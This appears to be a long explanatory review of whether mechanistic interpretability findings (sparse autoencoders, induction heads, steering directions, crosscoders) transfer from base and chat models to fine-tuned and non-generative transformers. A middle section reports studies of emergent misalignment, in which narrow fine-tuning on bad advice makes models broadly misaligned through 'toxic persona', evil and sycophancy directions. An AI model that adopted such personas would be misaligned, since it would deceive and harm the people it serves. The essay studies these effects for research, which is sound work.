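# Do interpretability findings from chat models hold in domain-specialized and non-generative transformers?

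## The models compared and what it means for a finding to transfer

Mechanistic interpretability research studies the numbers inside a neural network, along with its inputs and outputs, to try to explain how the network computes its output. Most of its results concern the transformer, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Chatbots generate text, but many other transformers instead classify documents, rank search results, turn sentences into vectors so that software can compare them, or forecast a series of numbers such as hourly electricity demand. Others generate text but have had further training on a narrow domain such as law or medicine.

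Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers developed and tested interpretability methods predominantly on transformers that generate text. Whether the findings transfer to other transformers is mostly an empirical question, but the answer also depends on what counts as transfer.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Each layer in a stack then computes an update from the vectors and adds it back to them, so every position in the input has a running sum, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that all layers use to pass information to one another. It has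 hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. If $h_\ell$ stands for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{FF}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. A head computes three vectors for every position $i$: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted values to the residual stream:

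$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j.$$

The queries and keys determine which positions a head reads from, and the values and the matrix $W_O$ determine what it copies from them. The feed-forward network processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a large matrix, applies a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size.

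### Three differences between the models

A text generator uses causal attention, which means that $a_{ij}$ is zero whenever position $j$ comes after position $i$. Without this restriction, the model could copy the next token during training instead of learning to predict it. An encoder such as Google's BERT lets every position attend to every other. Its vector for "bank" can therefore reflect the words "of the river" that follow it, which is impossible in a causal model.

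The models also differ in their output. A language model's final matrix turns the last vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores are converted into probabilities for the next token. A classifier produces a score for each label, an embedding model produces one vector for the whole text, and a forecaster produces future values or a distribution over them. Some interpretability tools depend on the vocabulary. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes one such tool, the logit lens. It multiplies a vector from a middle layer by the final matrix to show which tokens score highest at that stage. In a classifier, the same multiplication gives scores for only a handful of labels.

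Lastly, the models differ in whether their training starts from another model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A base model is a language model that has been pre-trained on general text and not trained further. A chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower task or body of data. A time-series foundation model is trained on many series of numbers so that it can forecast series it has not seen, and its training usually does not start from a language model's weights.

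| Model | Attention | Output | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Causal | Next token | Random |
| Chat model | Causal | Next token | A base model's |
| Domain-specialized language model | Causal | Next token | Usually a base or chat model's |
| Encoder | Two-way | Label, ranking score or embedding | Random, or an existing model's |
| Time-series foundation model | Causal or two-way, depending on the design | Forecast | Usually random |

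Whether one model was fine-tuned from another matters because the residual stream has no built-in axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Two models that start from different random weights can therefore hold the same information along unrelated directions, and a direction from one has no particular meaning in the other. A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's directions, so it at least makes sense to ask whether they still work.

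### Features and superposition

A feature is a direction in a model's activations (the vectors it computes as it runs) that represents a recognizable property of the input. For example, Rai and colleagues say a model may represent the token "dog" with features for "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". The projection of an activation onto a feature's direction measures how strongly that feature is present. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to have a causal role, so that raising or suppressing it changes the related behavior. They treat straight-line directions as a useful approximation, since some representations are curved or spread over several dimensions.

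Individual neurons make poor features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. For example, a plane can hold three features as directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the projections onto the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negatives to zero recovers the original strengths. If two features are active at strength 1, each gets a value of ½ instead of 1, and if all three are, they cancel out. The arrangement is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at a time. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) also stress this condition in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

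Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can respond to several things for reasons other than superposition, and that the standard tool for separating features can return readable features even where there is no superposition. Finding readable features in a new kind of model would therefore not be enough to show that superposition occurs there.

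### Sparse autoencoders

The tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that a researcher trains on the activations of the model under study. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use a version called TopK. For an activation $x$ with $d$ dimensions and a dictionary of $n$ entries, with $n$ usually much larger than $d$,

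$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 .$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every dictionary entry a score. The TopK step keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, whose columns are the feature directions, then builds the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from the remaining entries, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset. Training minimizes the squared error $\mathcal{L}$. Earlier SAEs had no fixed $k$ and instead penalized the total size of the feature activations, which also shrank activations that should have been large. Gao and colleagues trained their largest TopK SAE, with 16 million entries, on GPT-4.

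A common measure of an SAE is its unexplained variance:

$$\text{unexplained variance} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. Zero means a perfect reconstruction, and one means no improvement on always guessing the mean.

Another measure replaces the real activation with the reconstruction as the model runs and records how much worse the predictions get. Many papers compare this damage with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros, and on that scale the GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2%. But zeroing the activation harms predictions so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much pre-training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss, and got 10% of the compute used for GPT-4.

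SAE features also vary between training runs. Two SAEs with the same design and data but different random seeds often share fewer than half of their features, according to Barez and colleagues, though the frequent and clear-cut features tend to reappear. Any comparison of SAE features between two models therefore needs a control that compares two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same model. Without it, a mismatch between the features of a legal model and those of its general-purpose parent may come from the SAEs rather than from legal training.

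### Circuits and interventions

Features describe what a model represents. A circuit is a set of attention heads and other components, and the connections between them, that produces a behavior, such as continuing a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. Researchers find circuits and test features by changing something inside a running model and measuring the effect.

In activation patching, one runs a model on two inputs and copies chosen activations from one run into the other. Cunningham and colleagues used sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, so that the expected next word is "Bob". A second version replaced Bob with another name, such as Vanessa. Copying feature activations from the second run into the first pushes the prediction toward the new name if those features represent it. The researchers needed fewer patches to get the same effect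 with SAE features than with principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation in the activations.

Ablation removes a component or feature while the model runs. The same researchers found a feature in a small language model that activates on apostrophes. Ablating it mainly lowered the score of the token "s", as expected if the feature helps the model write "let's" and possessives.

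Steering adds a chosen direction $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the activations $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$. The direction may come from an SAE, or from subtracting the average activation on one set of inputs from the average on another. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports the best-known example, in Anthropic's chat model Claude 3 Sonnet. When the researchers held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

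These interventions don't strictly require a model that predicts the next token. Patching and ablation require only a number that can be measured before and after the intervention, such as a label's score or a forecast value. The effect of steering a forecasting model can be measured the same way, although nobody can judge it by reading the output.

### The findings whose transfer is at issue

Three results from language models come up again and again in attempts to study other transformers.

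The most general finding is that activations break down into sparse, readable features, supposedly in superposition. Cunningham and colleagues found such features in Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open base models. Templeton and colleagues then trained SAEs with up to 34 million dictionary entries on Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. For 82% of the features they checked in their smallest dictionary, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the SAE had not merely rediscovered neurons. The Sonnet results come from the chat model, but Templeton and colleagues report in a footnote that the method also works on the base model.

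Copying heads, or induction heads, form the best-understood circuit. In the sequence A B C A B, the natural continuation is C, and the circuit needs two heads in different layers to predict it.

1. A previous-token head copies information from each position to the next one. The position of C now carries a mark that B came before it.
2. The induction head, working at the second B, matches the current token against those marks. It attends to C and raises the probability of C as the next token.

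The second step depends on the first, which is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. The rule works whatever A, B and C are, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines the heads by a test on repeated random tokens, where memorized phrases don't help. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and its output raises that token's score (copying).

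Olsson and colleagues went further and proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it processes more of a text. They followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training, just as in-context learning jumped. When the researchers altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the jump moved too. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence for this role was mainly correlational, so it is weaker than the evidence that the heads exist.

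These were all base models, trained to predict the next token. The copying half of the definition of an induction head refers to a next-token score, which a classifier does not have. Anyone looking for induction heads in an encoder must therefore adapt the test. Researchers who reported copying heads in forecasting models faced a similar problem.

The remaining finding is that single directions can steer behavior, and its best-known demonstrations do come from chat models. Templeton and colleagues used prompts in the human-and-assistant format that Claude 3 Sonnet normally receives. One much-studied direction controls whether a model refuses a request, a behavior that chat training instills. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found for one model, task or set of inputs may fail on another.

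The label "findings from chat models" is loose, because researchers first found readable features and induction heads in base models. Applying those findings to chat models was already a transfer, which later experiments with base-model SAEs have examined directly.

### Direct reuse, recurrence and method transfer

A claim that a finding "transfers" can mean three different things, and they call for different evidence.

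Direct reuse means that the same dictionary, direction or set of heads works in the second model. A researcher can test this by running the first model's SAE, unchanged, on the second model's activations and comparing the unexplained variance, or by adding the same steering direction to both models. The two residual streams must have the same number of dimensions and roughly the same coordinates, so direct reuse is plausible for a fine-tuned model and its parent. Two models with separate origins would first need their coordinates aligned.

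Recurrence means that a researcher who studies the second model afresh finds the same kind of feature or mechanism. The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues studied recur in this sense, because they perform the same two steps in each model, although a head's position in one model does not predict its position in another. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish weak universality, where models converge on the same algorithms, from strong universality, where the representations themselves converge. They find better support for the weak form. They also describe cases in which an algorithm persists through a training run but different components come to carry it out. A list of heads from an early snapshot would then no longer identify the right heads in a later one.

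Method transfer means only that the research tool works on the second model, whatever it finds there. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is an example. It applies a TopK SAE to sentence embeddings, so $x$ is one vector for a whole sentence and not the residual stream at one token. The equations match those of Gao and colleagues, except that negative scores become zero before the TopK step and the encoder matrix is always the transpose of the decoder matrix. The dictionary is new, and the procedure does not try features from a language model on the embeddings, so it cannot demonstrate direct reuse.

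Readable features in the new dictionary would not be enough to establish recurrence either. Someone would also have to match them to a language model's features, control for random seeds, and show that the matched features have comparable functions. A low reconstruction error is even weaker evidence. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary with a single active entry could reconstruct every activation perfectly and have no structure. Papers that apply SAEs to a new kind of transformer often establish that the method runs and produces sensible results, which is useful to know, but readers can easily take them to have shown more.

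The distinction matters in practice, for example to a hospital that fine-tunes an open model such as Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1, for which public SAE dictionaries already exist. If direct reuse holds, the hospital can use the existing dictionary unchanged. If only recurrence holds, its engineers must train a new one but know roughly what to look for. If only the method transfers, they can apply it to their model but can't reliably predict the result.

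Researchers expect different findings to hold depending on which of three broad views of training they take. The first is that training mostly reuses what a model already has, changing when and how strongly existing features and circuits act. The second is that training builds new features and rewires circuits, so a feature dictionary or circuit diagram made earlier can go out of date. The third is that data and objective determine what forms inside a model, so an encoder or a forecaster will resemble a language model only to the extent that their data and tasks are similar.

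## The view that fine-tuning reuses features the model already has

There are good reasons to expect fine-tuning to reuse existing features. Pre-training on a large share of the internet exposes a model to apologies, refusals, sarcasm, legal briefs and medical advice, so the model probably already has features for most of what later training requires. Gradient descent also starts from the existing weights, and strengthening a useful feature should take a smaller change than building one. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) cites LIMA, a project in which fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples produced a competitive chat model. So little data seems unlikely to teach a model many new concepts.

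If this view is right, an SAE trained before fine-tuning should still reconstruct the model's activations afterwards. Old features should fire in new contexts, and the directions that produce new behaviors should already exist in the earlier model.

### Swapping dictionaries between base and chat models

The idea that SAEs still work after chat training comes from a 2024 experiment, which Galichin and colleagues take as their starting point. The researchers trained one SAE on a middle layer of a base model and another on the same layer of its chat version, using ordinary pre-training text for both. They then ran each SAE inside the other model, replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstructions. The table gives the results in the chat models, excluding a few unusually large activations, which are discussed below.

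| Chat model | SAE trained on | Active features per token | Loss without SAE | Loss with SAE | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Chat model | 101 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Base model | 126 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat model | 27 | 2.99 | 3.42 | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base model | 18 | 2.99 | 3.23 | 97.64% | 59.2% |
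| Gemma v1 2B | Chat model | 60 | 3.13 | 3.19 | 99.40% | 79.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Base model | 219 | 3.13 | 10.12 | 25.32% | −1,499% |

Loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. "Loss recovered" is the score on which the GPT-4 SAE got 98.2%, with zeroed activations at 0% and the model's normal loss at 100%. Zeroing the activations in the Mistral chat model gave a loss of 10.37, so for the base SAE

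$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{10.37 - 1.80}{10.37 - 1.70} = \frac{8.57}{8.67} \approx 98.85\%.$$

The comparison with zeroed activations makes transfer look nearly perfect, only 0.16 percentage points behind the chat model's own SAE, because that baseline is so poor. Zeroing the activations gives a loss of 10.37, the same as guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens in Mistral's vocabulary (ln 32,000). An SAE that raised the loss by 1.0 instead of 0.1 would still recover 88%.

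The base SAE does less well on explained variance, with 60.9% compared to 69.2% for the chat SAE. It therefore leaves 39.1% of the variance unexplained rather than 30.8%, an increase of more than a quarter, even though it uses 25 more active features per token.

For Qwen, the base SAE recovers more of the loss than the chat model's own SAE but explains 17 points less of the variance. The two measures can rank the SAEs differently because explained variance counts every direction in proportion to how much it varies, whether or not the model uses it, while loss recovered counts only what affects next-token prediction on the test text. A feature that matters in rare situations, such as one for dangerous requests, could be missing from the reconstruction without much effect on either measure. "Base SAEs transfer to chat models" is a fair summary of the loss figures, but those figures don't show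 that every feature survived fine-tuning.

The experiment also had clear failures. In Gemma v1 2B, the base SAE raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12. Its explained variance was negative because its reconstructions were much worse than always guessing the mean activation. The researchers found that this model's base and chat weights differed far more than is usual after fine-tuning. Direct reuse therefore seems to depend on how much fine-tuning changes the weights, which anyone with access to both models can check before reusing an SAE.

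The other failure involved the unusually large activations left out of the table. They made up about 0.2% of the activations in both Mistral models and came mostly from the start-of-text marker and newlines. Including them cut the variance that the base SAE explained in the Mistral chat model from 60.9% to 32.2%, although loss recovered fell only to 98.38%. In the Qwen chat model, explained variance fell to −160%.

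The researchers repaired the Mistral base SAE by training it further on 5 million activations from the chat model, compared with the 800 million tokens used to train an SAE from scratch. With the large activations included, the repaired SAE explained 65.4% of the variance, against 69.4% for the chat SAE, and used fewer active features. The researchers did not check whether its features were as easy to interpret as those of an SAE trained from scratch.

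Most of these tests used web text without chat formatting, which chat models don't normally process. On the Mistral chat model's own answers to about 50 instructions, both SAEs explained less of the variance, with the chat SAE at 54.4% and the base SAE at 49.7%. The gap between them narrowed, so the drop came more from the unfamiliar text than from the change of model.

Later work mostly supports the transfer. *Llama Scope* (2024) reports that an SAE trained on one layer of the Llama-3.1-8B base model raised the loss by 0.162 in that model and by 0.090 in the chat version. The paper warns that the smaller increase doesn't mean the SAE fits the chat model better, because the chat task may be less sensitive to errors. Google's Gemma Scope project confirmed the transfer for Gemma 2 9B, according to *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), so the failure on the first Gemma doesn't extend to the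 whole family. *DLM-Scope* (2026) extends the test to Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked tokens instead of always adding the next one. The base SAE worked about as well as one trained on the instruction-tuned version, except at the deepest layer tested.

### Feature drift

If fine-tuning barely changes the activations, an SAE trained before fine-tuning will still reconstruct them, whatever happens to the features. Galichin and colleagues argued that small changes only partly explain why old SAEs keep working. They proposed that fine-tuning changes some activations substantially, but by making existing features fire in new contexts or at new strengths, which they call feature drift.

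They studied base and chat versions of six models: Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B). At three depths in each base model, they trained a TopK SAE with 65,536 dictionary entries, 100 of them active at a time, on 2 billion tokens of web text. They then measured unexplained variance in three conditions:

1. the base model reading web text
2. the base model reading chat conversations
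3. the chat model reading chat conversations

The second condition changes only the data, which raised unexplained variance by about 5%. The third keeps that data and changes only the weights, which added another 2–3%. The researchers don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases, though percentage points seem more likely. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, despite a quarter as much training data. The Qwen2.5 models showed almost no loss in any condition, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pre-training data.

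Most of the loss came from the data, which matters for specialized models. A general-purpose SAE that does badly on a legal model reading contracts might do just as badly on the general-purpose parent reading the same contracts. Without the middle condition, a researcher could easily mistake an effect of the legal text for an effect of legal training.

The exact split may not hold elsewhere. Galichin and colleagues changed the data first and the weights second, and the opposite order could give different shares. The 2024 experiment, which used a different model and SAE design, kept the text fixed and changed only the weights. The variance explained by Mistral's base SAE fell from 68.1% in the base model to 60.9% in the chat model.

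To look for drift directly, the researchers ran both versions of each model on the same 10 million tokens of web text and compared the activations $x_{\text{base}}$ and $x_{\text{chat}}$ at each token. They kept only the pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.9, where a cosine of 1 means that the two vectors point in exactly the same direction. In the median model, this left 13.0% of tokens in the early layer, 17.1% in the middle layer and 12.7% in the late layer. On these tokens they computed two measures. The first is the Explained Ratio,

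$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}\big(x_{\text{chat}},\, \mathrm{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}})\big)}{\mathrm{MSE}\big(x_{\text{chat}},\, x_{\text{base}}\big)},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error between two vectors. An ER below 1 means that the old SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The other is the Intersection Ratio,

$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{|f_{\text{base}} \cap f_{\text{chat}}|}{|f_{\text{base}} \cup f_{\text{chat}}|},$$

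where $f_{\text{base}}$ and $f_{\text{chat}}$ are the sets of features active in the two models. It equals 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Across models and layers, ER ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and IR from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features on each side, an IR of 0.5 means that the two models share about 67 of them, and an IR of 0.1 means about 18.

Galichin and colleagues conclude from the two results that fine-tuning must have reassigned existing features, since the old dictionary still describes the changed activations but with different entries. They add causal evidence from a case study of refusal, in which existing features that respond to harmful requests in the chat model helped produce its refusals.

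### Does low overlap show that features were reassigned?

The filter partly explains the ER result. For two vectors of equal length, the squared distance between them is $2(1 - \cos\theta)$ times their squared length. This factor is 0.2 at the cutoff of 0.9 and grows as the cosine falls. Any SAE whose squared error is less than 0.2 times the activation's squared length will therefore score below 1 on every pair that passes the filter. At a cosine of 0.8, an SAE with an error of 0.2 times the squared length would score 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, in the middle of the reported range. An ER of 0.3 to 0.7 therefore suggests that the old SAE reconstructs activations changed by fine-tuning reasonably well. This is useful evidence for reuse, but it doesn't show that the SAE captured anything specific to chat.

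A different problem with the IR result is that it lacks a baseline. The two models read identical text, so without fine-tuning the overlap would be exactly 1, and fine-tuning must have caused the drop. But it may have done so either by giving some features a new function or by shifting the activation just enough to change which features ranked in the top 100. The researchers did not report IR for the tokens where the two activations were nearly identical. If the overlap were also low there, a low IR would be little evidence that features had taken on new functions.

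Two later papers suggest that this kind of turnover is common even when the weights don't change. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, computed the same overlap measure for 27 public SAEs on eight models, comparing a prompt with altered versions of it. They measured at the end of a phrase that stayed the same. Replacing a word elsewhere gave an average overlap of 0.78, and adding punctuation gave 0.69. Adding an irrelevant sentence or wrapping the prompt in a template lowered it to between 0.36 and 0.39, well inside the range that Galichin and colleagues found after fine-tuning.

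These figures are an imperfect baseline because added context gives the model new information, which should change some features, and because none of the 27 SAEs had a TopK design. Still, compared with them, an overlap of 0.4 is unremarkable. An overlap near 0.1, at the bottom of the range for fine-tuning, is harder to dismiss.

The TopK design adds its own instability, because a feature ranked 100th counts as active and one ranked 101st does not. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. For rare features in GPT-2 (those active between 0.5% and 5% of the time), the rate was 64.5% when the SAE kept 32 features and 49.7% when it kept 128. In one SAE that kept 128, the features closest to the cutoff disappeared 94.1% of the time and those farthest above it 0.6% of the time.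 Galichin and colleagues kept 100 features, so their SAEs probably have much the same instability. IR makes this worse by counting all active features equally, however strong they are.

A better test would add random noise to the base activations until their cosine similarity with the originals matched that of the chat activations, then measure the overlap. If fine-tuning changed many more features than noise of the same size, the case for reassignment would be much stronger. Weighting each feature by its strength would also help.

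Even with a perfect overlap test, an SAE trained before fine-tuning can't identify a new feature, because it can only represent activations using the features in its dictionary. Suppose three features are arranged 120 degrees apart in a plane, and fine-tuning adds a fourth direction midway between two of them. The new direction is exactly the sum of those two, so the SAE would reconstruct it perfectly as two old features firing together. Whether it is a new feature or a new combination of old ones depends on how the rest of the model uses it, which reconstruction error doesn't measure.

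Researchers can avoid this problem by training a crosscoder, a single dictionary for both models that can represent features only one of them has. One such analysis, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, reports that fine-tuning for reasoning repurposed shared features and suppressed some that only the base model used. These results mostly support the reuse view.

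### Persona directions that exist before fine-tuning

Some of the best evidence for reuse comes from experiments that find a direction before fine-tuning and show that it affects behavior. Many of these experiments study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained an SAE on GPT-4o's activations over pre-training text. They applied it to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and looked for features that had become more active. One of these, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, normally activates on quotes from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o toward this feature made it misaligned, and steering the fine-tuned models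 away from it suppressed their misalignment.

Their explanation is that pre-training teaches the model many characters, including malicious ones, and that strengthening a malicious character is an easy way to fit the bad advice. The change then affects answers on every topic. Reinforcement learning gave similar results, which supports this account. A reward is only a number and carries much less information than a written example, so it more plausibly selects an existing character than builds a new one.

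The SAE was trained before the fine-tuning, so it could only have found features the model already had. The steering result in the original model avoids this weakness because it shows that the direction could already produce the behavior. Wang and colleagues also note that their fine-tuning was brief, so they expected the representations to stay similar. More extensive training might require other tools.

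Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open chat models fine-tuned on medical, legal and security advice. They compared each model trained on bad advice with one trained on good advice from the same field, to cancel out the effects of the subject matter. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became stronger, and features for refusal and the assistant's identity became weaker. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Features picked at random from those that had shifted most almost never had this effect.

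Only 7–27% of the SAE features shifted at all. This is limited evidence that fine-tuning changes little, because the researchers used just 44 prompts, and most features in a dictionary of 131,000 or more would not activate on so few prompts in any case. The size of a feature's shift also didn't predict how well the feature worked for steering, so ranking features by how much they changed doesn't show which ones matter most.

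Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried to show that fine-tuning needs directions the model already has. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf found a small set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior in its training data. The result could mean that misalignment requires the persona directions or, more simply, that the intervention stopped the model from learning from that data at all.

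Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had already gone through chat training, so Nadaf's directions may have come from that training rather than from pre-training. The same question applies to work by Chen and colleagues (2025), which proponents of reuse often cite, because they developed their method for models that already follow instructions. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they extracted "persona vectors" for evil, sycophancy and hallucination by comparing a model's activations when a prompt called for the trait and when it called for the opposite. The vectors predicted and controlled how narrow fine-tuning changed a model's personality.

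Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted the persona vector method to base models by replacing the instructions with descriptions of a character. They tested snapshots of OLMo-3-7B saved during pre-training and found usable vectors after 0.22% of pre-training. Vectors from the base-model snapshots could also steer the finished chat model, so the directions for these traits predate chat training.

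The vectors do change during pre-training, though. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training. That is far more than chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the directions are still quite different. A vector can evidently steer a later model without closely matching the one extracted from that model. In a second model, Apertus-8B, however, "evil" vectors extracted before 13 trillion tokens of pre-training had almost no effect on the chat version.

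### Old directions with new effects

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the Llama-3.1-8B base model with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning model often backtracks, writing something like "Wait" and trying another approach. The researchers ran both models on the same reasoning texts and recorded their activations shortly before each instance of backtracking. They then subtracted the average activation over the full texts to get one steering vector per model.

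The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and either one made the reasoning model backtrack more. The base model's vector did not directly raise the scores of words such as "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract than the word itself. The vector explains only part of the behavior, since its direction is often present without backtracking and sometimes absent when backtracking occurs. The study covers only one pair of models.

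Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model already had the direction, but fine-tuning must have changed how later parts of the network respond to it. Ward and colleagues describe this as repurposing an old representation to form a new circuit. In this case, an SAE trained on the base model could contain the right feature and still mislead researchers about what the feature does after fine-tuning.

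## The view that fine-tuning creates features and rewires circuits

Fine-tuning teaches some things that pre-training barely covers. A chat model has to learn special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and its own begins, as well as facts about itself, such as its name. A small model that answers fewer than one in five sums correctly before fine-tuning and about four in five afterwards has presumably developed some new internal mechanisms. If so, an SAE or circuit diagram made before fine-tuning could lack the parts that matter most in the specialized model.

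### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which can represent features that an SAE trained before fine-tuning would miss. To compare a base model with its chat version, one runs both on the same text and records their activations $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$ at the same layer and token. Each dictionary entry $j$ has a single strength $f_j$, computed from both activations, but two decoder vectors, one per model:

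$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

Training minimizes the squared error in both models plus a sparsity penalty, whose weight is $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right).$$

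A feature that helps to reconstruct only the chat activations has no use for a base vector, so training should shrink that vector to nothing. The relative lengths of the two vectors therefore give a score for how new a feature is:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)}\right).$$

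A score of 0.5 means the vectors are equally long, 1 means the base vector has zero length, and 0 means the chat vector does. A common cutoff for a "chat-only" feature is 0.9, where the base vector is a fifth as long as the chat vector.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell clearly into shared, base-only and chat-only groups. Each model had 4,000 to 5,000 features of its own. Almost all the shared features pointed in nearly the same direction in both models, but a few thousand pointed in unrelated or opposed directions. The researchers suspected that the chat model used these concepts from the base model in a new way.

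Even if the results are taken at face value, about 99% of the features were shared between the models. The remaining 1% might account for most of the change in behavior, which would support the view that fine-tuning builds features. But Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of these model-specific features, and they presented the work as preliminary.

The base model also had about as many features of its own as the chat model, which was odd because fine-tuning was supposed to add features. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that model-specific features fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. They attribute this to limited space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error in two models and a model-specific one in only one, so a model-specific feature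 has to respond to more things to be worth including.

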